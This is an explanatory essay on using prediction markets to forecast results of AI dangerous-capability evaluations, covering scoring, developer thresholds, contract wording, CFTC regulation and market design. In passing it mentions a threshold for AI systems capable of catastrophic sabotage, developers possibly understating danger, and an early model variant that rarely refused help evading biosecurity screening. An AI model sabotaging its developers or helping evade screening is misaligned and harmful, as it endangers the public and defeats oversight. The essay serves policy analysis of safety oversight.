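# Prediction Markets on AI Evaluation Results: Could They Improve Safety Decisions?

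## What would be predicted, and for whom

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for abilities that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Several have published policies that tie their safety measures to the test results. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so others can read the price as a probability. Economists have run such markets since 1988, at first on elections. A newer idea is to use them, or similar methods without money, to estimate the probability of an AI safety test result before anyone knows it.

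Whether that is worth doing depends partly on how good the forecasts would be, and at least as much on whether anyone who can slow a training run, tighten security or write a rule would act differently because of them.

### Prices, probabilities and scores

A prediction market might offer a contract that pays $1 if a certain model passes a certain test by the end of March, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 30 cents, a trader who gives the model a 50% chance of passing expects an average gain of 20 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who gives it a 10% chance would rather sell, which pushes the price down. The price stops moving when neither side is willing or able to trade more, and people read a price of 30 cents as roughly a 30% chance. After March ends, someone has to check the source named in the contract, decide whether the model passed,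 and pay the winners. This step, called settlement, is harder for AI tests than it sounds.

A forecasting platform collects probability estimates from many people and combines them, for instance by taking the median, without any trading. Metaculus is a well-known example. Its former chief technology officer, in a review for Asterisk (2026), credits it with thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years.

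Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a forecaster calls 30% likely, about three in ten should come true. The Brier score measures accuracy question by question. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the 30-cent contract:

If the model passes: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

If the model fails: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09

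The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over many questions. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but states *q* should expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

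A perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a worse Brier score than a slightly miscalibrated one. Suppose ten models take a test and three pass. A forecaster who gave every model a 30% chance of passing is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21 (lower is better), and the forecasts don't show which three models to worry about. A forecaster who gave those three a 90% chance and the rest 10% is slightly miscalibrated but scores 0.01. The second forecaster's forecasts are far more useful for safety decisions.

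### The tests and the thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Some are question sets that a computer can grade, while others give the model a long task. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) picks out several from the technical report OpenAI published with its GPT-6.2 models. In one, the group Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, using harmless stand-in organisms. Another uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model is given the background to the experiments and asked how likely each one is to support a given hypothesis. Experiments with people are among the slowest and most expensive evaluations. They include uplift studies, which compare how people do on a task with and without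 AI help.

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The framework is the company's main safety policy, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a companion text on California and EU law.

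A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, lists its own thresholds.

| Area | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Anthropic |
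|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a person | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons; separately, stands in for the rare specialists whom a novel weapon would require |
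| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | No threshold |
| AI research | Worth a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automated research, for example a model generation's progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, kept up for several months | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part through automation |

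Anthropic has one more threshold, for AI systems with enough access and enough capacity for subterfuge that they could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage.

No entry in that table is a test score. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", levels set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold, and can order slower "deep dives" such as expert probing or laboratory studies. People then judge the evidence as a whole. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists one set of biology evaluations for High and another for Critical. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. A forecaster who predicts a rating must therefore predict how people will judge the evidence as well as how the model will perform.

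At OpenAI the committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders. It reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides, and can also decide without waiting for the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. They need explicit approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems make the added risk small.

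Anthropic has also loosened the consequences of crossing a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace. GovAI adds that such frameworks have become a foundation for law in California, New York and the EU, so regulators also have a use for the evaluation results.

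An evaluation result can still change a company's plans overnight. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI had run the evaluations over the previous few days and reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in one stage of training for the company's latest models, a hold on its largest planned run, and "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Astra result was only partly responsible, because a separate security incident involving the company Hugging Face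 had also contributed. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the most powerful cyber abilities would remain limited to a small group of trusted testers.

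Traders could have bet on several events that month: whether Astra would beat a given score on a cyber test, whether OpenAI would say that it could not rule out Critical, whether it would later confirm the rating, and whether it would pause any training. The last three happened, on different dates and for partly different reasons. A security team planning its work would have cared most about a forecast of the rating. An official deciding whether to call the company might have wanted a forecast of the earlier announcement, and a rival might have wanted a forecast of the pause.

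### Why forecast a result at all

Prediction markets appeal partly because of their record elsewhere. In 1988 a market at the University of Iowa let people trade on the shares of the presidential vote. Its closing prices were closer to the result than six major polls, including Gallup and Harris, according to *When Markets Beat the Polls* (Stix, 2008). *The Promise of Prediction Markets* (Arrow, Forsythe and colleagues, 2008), a statement by 22 scholars in the journal *Science*, called group prediction "a potent research tool" and asked governments to free it from unnecessary restrictions. It argued that markets had already succeeded in a variety of settings and that American gambling law was the main deterrent to their use.

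That obstacle has shrunk considerably. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two big public exchanges, now handle billions of dollars a month. But according to Asterisk, about 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting. A few dozen markets concern AI, with about $25 million in volume, mostly on which company will have the top model on a given date. Asterisk judges these markets too poor to inform decisions, partly because Kalshi's weekly contracts rely on a ranking based on users' votes. Freedom to trade has produced many forecasts, but few of the kind described in the 2008 statement.

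The best argument for forecasting AI evaluations in particular is that it gives developers more time to prepare, since a model can't be tested until it exists and good security takes a while to build. OpenAI spent August 2026 moving workloads into isolated environments one at a time, while much of the research on Astra was on hold. If, hypothetically, a credible forecast in the spring had put the chance of a Critical rating at 40%, OpenAI would have had a reason to start then. But its staff may well have expected the result, and its policy already calls for work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross a threshold. A public forecast would have added most for people outside the company, who had no such expectation.

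Knowledge that would help predict evaluation results is spread across several groups. The developer's staff know how they trained the model and how it did on internal tests. Outside testers know their own tests well but often little else. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that these testers can commonly question a model but not see its internals, and that they get little technical information and have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers who follow trends across companies have further relevant knowledge. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices combine scattered knowledge of this sort better than any central planner could. A market would reward each of these people for acting on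 what they know without having to explain it, though many of the best informed may not be allowed to trade.

A less obvious benefit is that markets would record how surprising each result was. *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Without dated forecasts, it is hard to tell whether this happened earlier or later than informed people expected, because anyone can claim afterwards to have seen it coming. With them, a regulator could check whether results keep arriving earlier than forecast and, if so, ask for wider safety margins next time.

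Some people who work on AI safety would go further and have outsiders subsidise markets on what is happening inside AI companies. Well-informed traders can expect to win the subsidy, so the sponsor is paying for information. Supporters hope that prices would reveal what insiders know and keep the public and policymakers aware of it, much as market odds fed the debate over replacing Joe Biden as a candidate in 2024. Even they see drawbacks. Prices might leak something dangerous, and staff who expect leaks may behave worse, for example by writing less down. Traders who think AI could kill everyone or upend the economy have little reason to care about a payout that would come afterwards, which would distort prices on the questions that matter most. The winnings might also go largely to employees of the companies that the public is trying to watch.

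Governments have been possible customers for this kind of information before. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the Pentagon's research agency that would have let people trade on geopolitical risks, such as whether American forces would leave a given country within two years. The project became public in July 2003 and was cancelled after an outcry. An AI developer can often get its answer by running the evaluation, whereas the Pentagon could not have run a test to find out when its troops would leave.

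### When the test can simply be run

The main argument against these markets is that a company with the model and an automated test can get the result itself, and a price of 30 cents is a poor substitute for it. OpenAI already runs automated evaluations on every model its policy covers before release, so the people deciding have the results when they decide, and the forecast is out of date. A forecast can also do harm if a company uses a low price as an excuse to test less. Accurate forecasts don't necessarily influence decisions either. Metaculus has been well calibrated for a decade but, in Asterisk's judgement, has had minimal effect on institutions. On this view, the money and attention would do more good if they went to better tests.

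The objection is right when the test is inexpensive, the model is finished, and the people using the result trust the tester. It weakens as each of these conditions fails.

The case against forecasting is weakest for a model that nobody has trained yet. Anthropic's plans for the point at which AI can automate its research include "moonshot" security projects, meant to protect against the best-resourced attackers in the world. If work on such a project starts only when a test comes back positive, no one can expect it to be ready in time. Whoever sets the budget therefore has to rely on some kind of forecast, and can only choose whether to record it and check its accuracy later.

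A laboratory study with human participants is too slow to repeat for every release, so someone has to choose which models get one. A forecast of the study's result helps with that choice. If the forecast chance of finding a dangerous capability is 2%, the study would probably confirm what everyone thinks, while at 40% it could change a decision. The choice also depends on how severe the harm would be, since even 2% may be high enough to justify a study when the possible harm is a pandemic.

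Secrecy also affects who would find a forecast useful. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of a biology test by SecureBio, an independent testing group. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published a summary on 2 December. The preliminary findings were of practical use to OpenAI. An early variant with some of its protections switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. During those weeks, OpenAI had no need for a forecast of SecureBio's results because it was about to receive them directly, but a forecast could have helped a health ministry, which had no such access. The wait can be longer for models that a company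 uses only internally. Anthropic allows itself up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public.

Distrust of the tester is the hardest condition for a market to make use of. Charnock and colleagues stress false negatives, cases where an evaluation misses a dangerous ability, and argue that fuller outside access would make them less likely and give governments and the public more reason to believe the results. For a market to forecast the ability itself, its contract has to pay out on a test by someone other than the developer. If it pays out on the developer's own published rating, traders will forecast that rating, including any tendency to understate the danger. A trader who is sure that the model is dangerous, and equally sure that the company will not admit it, should then bet on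 "no".

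## Writing a contract on an evaluation result

The trader who bets on "no" has read the contract correctly, because it pays on what the company publishes, and a price can only reflect the event that triggers the payment. Two contracts about the same danger can therefore trade at very different prices even when everyone agrees about the model. Most of the difference comes from how each contract specifies which model is tested, which version of the test is used, who the testers are, how hard they try, whose report counts, the deadline, and what happens if no report appears.

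### What the wording has to fix

Suppose traders can buy a contract on whether "OpenAI's next model" will pass a biology test. In November 2026 that phrase could have meant GPT-6.2 Astra or the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, and Astra came in several variants, including the early and updated ones that SecureBio tested. A contract on the updated variant, which had stricter refusals, would mostly have forecast how well the protections worked. Someone worried about ordinary customers might want that forecast, but if the concern is that thieves will steal the model and strip out its protections, a contract on a variant without protections would be more useful.

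The contract needs to name the version of the test. Testers replace questions that have leaked or that every model now gets right, and the same model may score 60% on the old version and 40% on the new one. If the contract names only the test, its price will partly reflect traders' guesses about when the testers will release a new version.

Elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 10% for one attempt and about 65% for ten. A contract that pays $1 if the model "can do" the task is then worth 10 cents or 65 cents, depending on *k*, which many people would leave out of the question. The right *k* depends on the purpose. A hacker who can check each result in seconds gets many attempts, while someone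 who needs weeks of laboratory work to test the model's advice gets few. Tools and further training also raise scores, and no formula gives the size of their effect, so the contract has to refer to a written protocol.

The right settlement date depends on the settlement source. SecureBio did not publish its summary on GPT-6.2 Astra until December, weeks after OpenAI had the final report. A contract that required a public report by the end of November would have expired before the summary came out, even though OpenAI already had the result.

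Silence is the hardest case. Suppose traders agree that a model has a 60% chance of passing a test for a dangerous ability. A pass is awkward news for the company, so they expect it to publish a pass 40% of the time and a fail 80% of the time. The possible outcomes are:

Published pass: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

Published fail: 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32

Nothing published: 1 − 0.24 − 0.32 = 0.44

If silence counts as "no", the contract is worth 24 cents. If the exchange instead cancels all trades and returns the money when the company publishes nothing, a buyer gains or loses only when the company publishes, so the fair price is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.32), or about 43 cents. Traders believe that the chance of a pass is 60%. Both prices are lower than that, so an official who took either one as the chance that the model is dangerous would be falsely reassured.

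### Clear rules and vague ones

Polymarket's contracts on the Arena leaderboard specify most of these points in advance. Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt, lets them vote for the better one, and turns the votes into a score for each model. According to the rules on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, one contract paid "yes" if any model owned by Google had the highest score at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2025. A tie went to the company whose name came first in the alphabet, so Google would have beaten xAI. If the leaderboard was offline at noon, the contract stayed open until the site came back. If it never did, Polymarket would use "another resolution source", which the rules did not name.

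The alphabetical tie-break is arbitrary, but it is much better than leaving traders to argue over who won. If traders see a 4% chance of a tie between Google and xAI at the top, the rule adds 4 cents to the price of the Google contract. The check time matters too, since a company could lead all year, fall behind on the morning of the 31st and lose.

Arena can also correct its scores for style, because voters tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. In a close race, this "style control" can change the winner. Other Polymarket contracts on the leaderboard specify whether it is on. The rules for the Google contract don't mention it, so traders had to assume that the site's default scores would count.

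This carefully worded question is of little use for safety, because a model can please voters without being dangerous. Metaculus has asked questions more relevant to safety, including whether developers will submit to third-party evaluations and whether one will pause because of dangerous capabilities. Those are harder to word. A question about whether outsiders "evaluated" a model would resolve "yes" if they had a few days with it, as testers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or three months with full access to its internals.

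OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows how much the answer to a question about a pause can depend on its wording. "Will OpenAI pause any training?" would have settled as "yes", because OpenAI stopped one stage for two weeks. "Will OpenAI pause all training for a month?" would presumably have settled as "no". "Will OpenAI pause because of an evaluation?" would have required someone to decide how much an evaluation must contribute to count as the cause, since the Astra result was only one of the reasons and OpenAI's account doesn't specify how much each contributed.

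### Two questions that broke

In 2023 Anthropic published a scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Level 3 described systems that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or that showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned that definition into a question on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money. He was to settle the question, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, using his best judgement and giving large weight to Anthropic's statements.

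In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards switched on, calling this "a precautionary and provisional action". It had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule that out. The market resolved "yes" on 23 May. One trader objected that the question was about what the model could do, which Anthropic had declined to answer. Someone also commented that the evidence seemed insufficient and asked for a response. The reply was that a model that needs ASL-3 precautions is an ASL-3 model, because that is how danger works in practice.

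The objectors had the better reading of the text, which defined ASL-3 by what a system could do. Mowshowitz had also agreed earlier to wait for Anthropic's judgement unless the answer was obvious, and more than seven months remained before the deadline. Still, a security team might well have cared more about the event the market paid on, the introduction of safeguards, since these were real whether or not the system had crossed the capability threshold. The wording used one label for both events, so nobody looking at the price in April could tell which one traders were forecasting.

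The market could also resolve "yes" in a third way, if a model had "low-level autonomous capabilities". Manifold's rules interpreted this as enough capability to tempt reasonable people to give the model real tasks with real stakes, expecting that to make economic sense. Someone who thought coding agents would soon be that good could have bought "yes" without any view on weapons.

The difference between "cannot rule out" and "has crossed" is likely to keep causing disputes, because developers act when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra. The company confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September. If a contract on whether Astra "reached" Critical had expired the day before, traders would have had the Manifold argument again, with real money at stake if an exchange had listed it.

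The other, simpler failure involved OpenAI's safety framework, which used to rate models for persuasion, meaning the ability to change what people believe or do. The company removed that category in April 2025 while a forecast of its persuasion rating was still open, so it was no longer going to publish the number people had been asked to predict.

If a developer stops rating its models for persuasion, no way of closing a question about that rating is fully satisfactory. If the platform counts the missing rating as "no", a forecaster who put the chance of a high rating at 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and one who put it at 40% gets a worse score of 0.16, although nobody learned anything about persuasion. Cancelling the question is fairer, but it leaves the forecasts unscored. Tying the question to a dated version of the framework helps if the developer changes a definition, but not if it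 stops measuring. Developers revise their policies often enough that a contract lasting a year should include a rule for missing ratings.

### A score, a declaration or a harm

A contract can pay out based on a raw test score, a developer's declaration that a model has crossed a threshold, or real-world harm. Each of these options has a different weakness.

| What the contract pays on | Clarity | Relevance to safety | Who controls the outcome |
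|---|---|---|---|
| A raw score, such as 12 of 20 tasks | High, once the version and elicitation are fixed | Medium: thresholds are not scores, but scores feed into them | Mostly the tester, plus the developer through training and access |
| A developer's declaration | Medium: "cannot rule out" is not "has crossed" | High: safeguards depend on it | Almost entirely the developer's leaders |
| A real-world harm | Low: investigators must establish what happened and whether AI mattered | Highest, but the answer comes too late to prevent that harm | Attackers, defenders and chance |

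Declarations trigger the policies' requirements, which makes them attractive to write contracts on. But a few executives decide what to declare and when, and they can change the categories or publish nothing. Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold, so there is no Anthropic declaration on cybersecurity to forecast, however capable its models become.

Harm is a poor subject for a contract, even though it is what everyone ultimately cares about. If an attack on a hospital network involves some AI-written code, investigators may take a year to say who did it and may never say whether the attackers would have succeeded without the model. The worst harms are also rare. A contract that pays $1 if a one-in-a-thousand event happens is worth a tenth of a cent, and at that price it is hard to tell a tripling of the risk from noise.

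The remaining option is the score, a dull but workable target. Its weakness is that it may not be relevant to a decision, but the person writing the contract can reduce this problem by choosing a cut-off at which someone has a decision to make. A separate contract can cover the declaration. If traders put the chance of a high score at 60% and the chance of a declaration at 20%, it is worth asking the company why. The company may have other evidence that the model is safe, or traders may expect it to be slow to make the declaration.

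### A draft contract

The following draft concerns biology. The test and the tester, Harbor Biosecurity, are invented.

1. The contract pays $1 if the model completes at least 12 of the 20 tasks in version 2.0 of the Laboratory Workflow Test, and nothing if it completes fewer.
2. "The model" means the first one that OpenAI offers to all paying customers between 1 February and 30 June 2027 and describes as its most capable. Later updates to it do not count.
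3. Testers use a variant trained not to refuse, the tools listed in the test's protocol of 15 January 2027, and ten attempts at each task. One successful attempt completes the task.
4. Harbor Biosecurity runs the test and decides the score.
5. The exchange settles on the score in Harbor's public report, including any correction that Harbor publishes within 14 days. Company statements and press reports do not count.
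6. If Harbor publishes no score that meets these terms by 30 September 2027, the exchange cancels all trades and returns the money. A companion contract pays $1 in that case.
7. Trading closes when Harbor gets access to a model that could qualify. Staff and contractors of OpenAI, Harbor and the exchange may not trade at any time.
8. Three outsiders, whom the exchange names before trading opens, decide any dispute within ten days on the wording above.

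Whoever will use the forecast should set the cut-off in the first clause. If a health ministry would commission a study with human participants at 12 tasks, the cut-off should be 12. The exchange could also list the same contract at several cut-offs. Prices of 80 cents for at least 8 tasks, 45 cents for at least 12 and 10 cents for at least 16 would imply a 35% chance of a score from 8 to 11, which is more useful for planning than a single yes-or-no forecast.

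The second clause lets people trade before the model has a name. It leaves OpenAI some control over which model counts, since the company decides what to call its most capable model. It also excludes models that OpenAI only uses internally, which matters because OpenAI restricted work with Astra weeks before releasing it. The narrower contract is still better, because an outside tester may never see an internal model, and then nobody could settle a contract that covered it.

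The third clause should specify a model variant that doesn't refuse requests if the concern is theft of the model or users getting around its protections. Allowing ten attempts brings the result closer to what a patient user could get. It also makes a "yes" more likely, so anyone who quotes the market price should mention the number of attempts.

Clauses four and five separate the person who scores the test from the company with an interest in the score. The contract allows corrections because testers make mistakes, but it limits the correction period because the exchange could otherwise have to claw back money months later.

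The sixth clause keeps the refund rule but adds a companion contract on whether the result will go unpublished, to show how much unpublished results could change the forecast. In the earlier example, the main contract trades at 43 cents and the companion at 44, which implies a 56% chance of publication. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.56 gives a 24% chance of a published pass. The overall chance of a pass could be anywhere from 24% to 68%, since none or all of the unpublished results might be passes. If Harbor promises in advance to publish whatever it finds, and the companion falls to 5 cents, a main price of 60 cents narrows that range to between 57% and 62%. The promise to publish therefore improves the forecast more than any change to the trading rules.

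Closing the market early, as in clause seven, prevents anyone from trading on a score that Harbor already has. But it also reveals that testing has begun, which OpenAI may dislike. The last clause responds to the Opus 4 dispute, where the person who wrote the question also applied his own judgement to it. Outsiders can make mistakes too, but traders know beforehand who those outsiders are and what they may consider.

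### What an American exchange may list

An exchange that takes real money in the United States must also satisfy the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees such markets. On 4 December 2026, the agency approved a final rule on which contracts it may block. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule amends Regulation 40.11 and takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register. The agency can block a contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or anything unlawful under federal or state law if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest.

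The older wording was broader. In the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an exchange "shall not list" a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" any of those activities. Read literally, that could cover almost any question about AI and biological weapons. Under the new test, as described in EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the rule covers a contract when its settlement depends on an event within one of the listed activities.

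The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), as proposed in June, illustrates the test. A contract on whether someone will commit a murder involves unlawful activity, but a contract on whether a court convicts Bernard Madoff of fraud does not, because a conviction is a lawful act. A contract on new airport screening does not involve terrorism, but a contract does if it pays when a cyberattack shuts down New York's electricity transmission for more than a day and a federal agency attributes the attack to a state-sponsored or politically motivated group.

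By that reasoning, the rule should not cover the draft contract, since Harbor would be running a lawful test and publishing a number. It should not cover a contract on OpenAI's declaration either. The rule does cover contracts on particular attacks. It doesn't ban them automatically, but EconoTimes reports that the CFTC expects to find that, in the overwhelming majority of cases, contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are contrary to the public interest. A public outcry ended the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market in 2003, and regulators now have a written procedure for blocking similar contracts.

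The CFTC might still allow some contracts on harm. Its proposal was more lenient toward contracts on general crime rates over long periods, which insurers could use and which don't give anyone much reason to commit a particular crime. A contract on a year's total losses to cybercrime might qualify, but it would reveal little about how much of the loss was due to AI.

For contracts inside the rule, the agency gives no fixed weight to manipulation and the misuse of nonpublic information. It considers them together with the contract's value for hedging and price discovery, the clarity of its settlement terms and the exchange's ability to police it. The proposal indicates that knowledge held by a few people who are legally barred from trading would count against a contract, as would information sensitive enough that outsiders might bribe someone for it. An unpublished biology evaluation closely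 fits that description. Barring likely insiders, checking customers' identities and watching for suspicious trades would count in the contract's favour, which is another reason for clause seven. Manipulation also matters for contracts outside the rule, because exchanges have a general duty not to list anything readily susceptible to it.

The review timetable is poorly suited to evaluation contracts. A review must begin within 10 days of listing. The exchange receives written concerns by day 15 of the review and has until day 30 to respond. Agency staff may make a recommendation by day 60, and the commission has until day 90 to issue an order. If it issues none, the contract may stay listed. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks from first access to final report, so a contract opened shortly before such a test could expire before the exchange's response was due.

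It is unclear how the proposal would treat a contract on bioweapon-related capability. Making a biological weapon is a crime, but simulating some of the steps with harmless organisms is not. A contract that pays when study participants "complete the steps needed to produce a pathogen" would settle on a lawful simulation of a crime, and none of the proposal's examples covers a simulation. The draft avoids most of this problem by paying on a count of tasks. Cyber tests raise a different question, whether they count as gaming, which the rule defines as a rule-bound activity for recreation or entertainment with measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. A public hacking tournament could meet that definition, but the same puzzles in a laboratory test probably would not, because participants wouldn't be solving them for recreation or entertainment.

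The agency can also add similar activities to the list through another rule. In the proposal, it rejected the legal reasoning of its 2012 and 2023 orders, which had looked at election contracts as a whole instead of at the event that settled them. A later commission could return to that reasoning. The part of the underlying statute most relevant to event contracts also refers to events "beyond the control of the parties". If an OpenAI executive bought a contract on OpenAI's own rating, the event would arguably fail that condition.

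An exchange can ask the CFTC to approve a contract in advance instead of certifying for itself that the contract is lawful. The CFTC's proposal describes requesting approval as a way to get a definitive answer, whereas informal staff guidance is not binding. The rule applies only to entities registered with the agency, so Metaculus, where nobody trades, could put the draft question to its forecasters without seeking approval.

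## How a price forms when few people trade

If an exchange lists the draft contract, perhaps a dozen people in the world will know enough about Harbor's laboratory test to have a view worth trading on. Kalshi and Polymarket match their customers through an order book, a public list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A trader who offers to buy at 40 cents has to wait until somebody accepts. That takes seconds in a presidential election market, but it could take days in a market on Harbor's test, because the other eleven people may look at the page only once a week.

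Leaving an offer open is also risky. If a trader offers to buy at 40 cents and overnight news makes a pass less likely, whoever reads the news first can sell to them at that price. A careful trader therefore bids less or doesn't bid at all. Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, called this the thin-market problem. In the extreme case, one person has relevant information and everyone else knows they have none. An ordinary market can't get that person's information, because nobody will trade with them.

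### Why a willing partner is bad news

Even if all twelve are watching at the same moment, they may refuse to trade. When two people bet only to make money, one wins exactly what the other loses, so a stranger's eagerness to bet is evidence that the stranger knows something. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*.

Their numerical example carries over easily to a bet on a model test. The evidence can take five forms, and before anyone looks at it, everybody agrees on these chances:

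| Form of the evidence | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Suppose a tester can bet a researcher one dollar that a model will pass. The evidence about the model takes one of five forms. The tester can tell only whether it is form 1–2, 3–4 or 5, and the researcher only whether it is 1, 2–3 or 4–5. If it is form 3, the tester knows that it is 3 or 4, which makes a pass twice as likely as a fail. The researcher knows that it is 2 or 3, which makes a fail twice as likely as a pass, so both are keen to bet.

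Each then considers why the other is willing to bet. A researcher who sees form 1 would never bet against a pass, because the model passes that form four times in five. So if the tester sees 1–2 and the researcher is willing to bet, the form must be 2, which the model usually fails, and the tester should refuse. The researcher can work this out too, so a researcher who sees 2–3 and finds the tester willing can rule out form 2, which leaves form 3 and an even chance. The same reasoning from the other end of the table brings the tester to an even chance as well. Each began with odds of two to one in their favour and now sees only an even chance, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline the bet.

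The theorem needs strong assumptions. The traders must agree on how to interpret the evidence, have no risks left to insure against, and know that everyone else reasons the same way. Real people bet for fun, to show off, or because they overrate themselves, and their losses attract well-informed traders. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts on Kalshi up to April 2025. Averaged over contracts, people who posted offers lost about 10% of their stake and people who accepted those offers lost about 31%. Posting an offer on Kalshi is evidently less risky than the theory suggests, at least when the other side is betting for fun on events like the Oscars, but few people seem likely to bet for fun on version 2.0 of the Laboratory Workflow Test.

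### A sponsor who always trades

If nobody will lose money for fun, a sponsor can agree to lose some on purpose. Hanson's market scoring rule is an automated trader that quotes a price to anyone at any time, with a cap on what the sponsor can lose. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, sets out the logarithmic version. Let *q*₁ be the number of "yes" shares that the rule has sold so far and *q*₂ the number of "no" shares, where a share is one unit of the contract. Then define:

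C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of the next tiny piece of a "yes" share is:

p = e^(q₁/b) ÷ (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

The sponsor chooses *b*, in dollars. The larger it is, the more shares it takes to move the price.

The price starts at 50 cents. Suppose *b* = $100 and a trader believes the model has an 80% chance of passing. She keeps buying until the price reaches 80 cents.

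Shares bought: 100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 138.6

Cost: 100 × ln 5 − 100 × ln 2 = $91.63

Profit if the model passes: $138.63 − $91.63 = $47.00

Expected profit if 80% is right: 0.80 × $47.00 − 0.20 × $91.63 = $19.27

She pays about 66 cents a share on average, since the price climbs as she buys.

If the model passes, the sponsor's loss simplifies to *b* ln(last price ÷ first price), which here is 100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.50), or $47.00. Because the last price can't go above $1, a contract that starts at 50 cents can cost the sponsor at most *b* ln 2, or $69.31. The same limit applies if the model fails.

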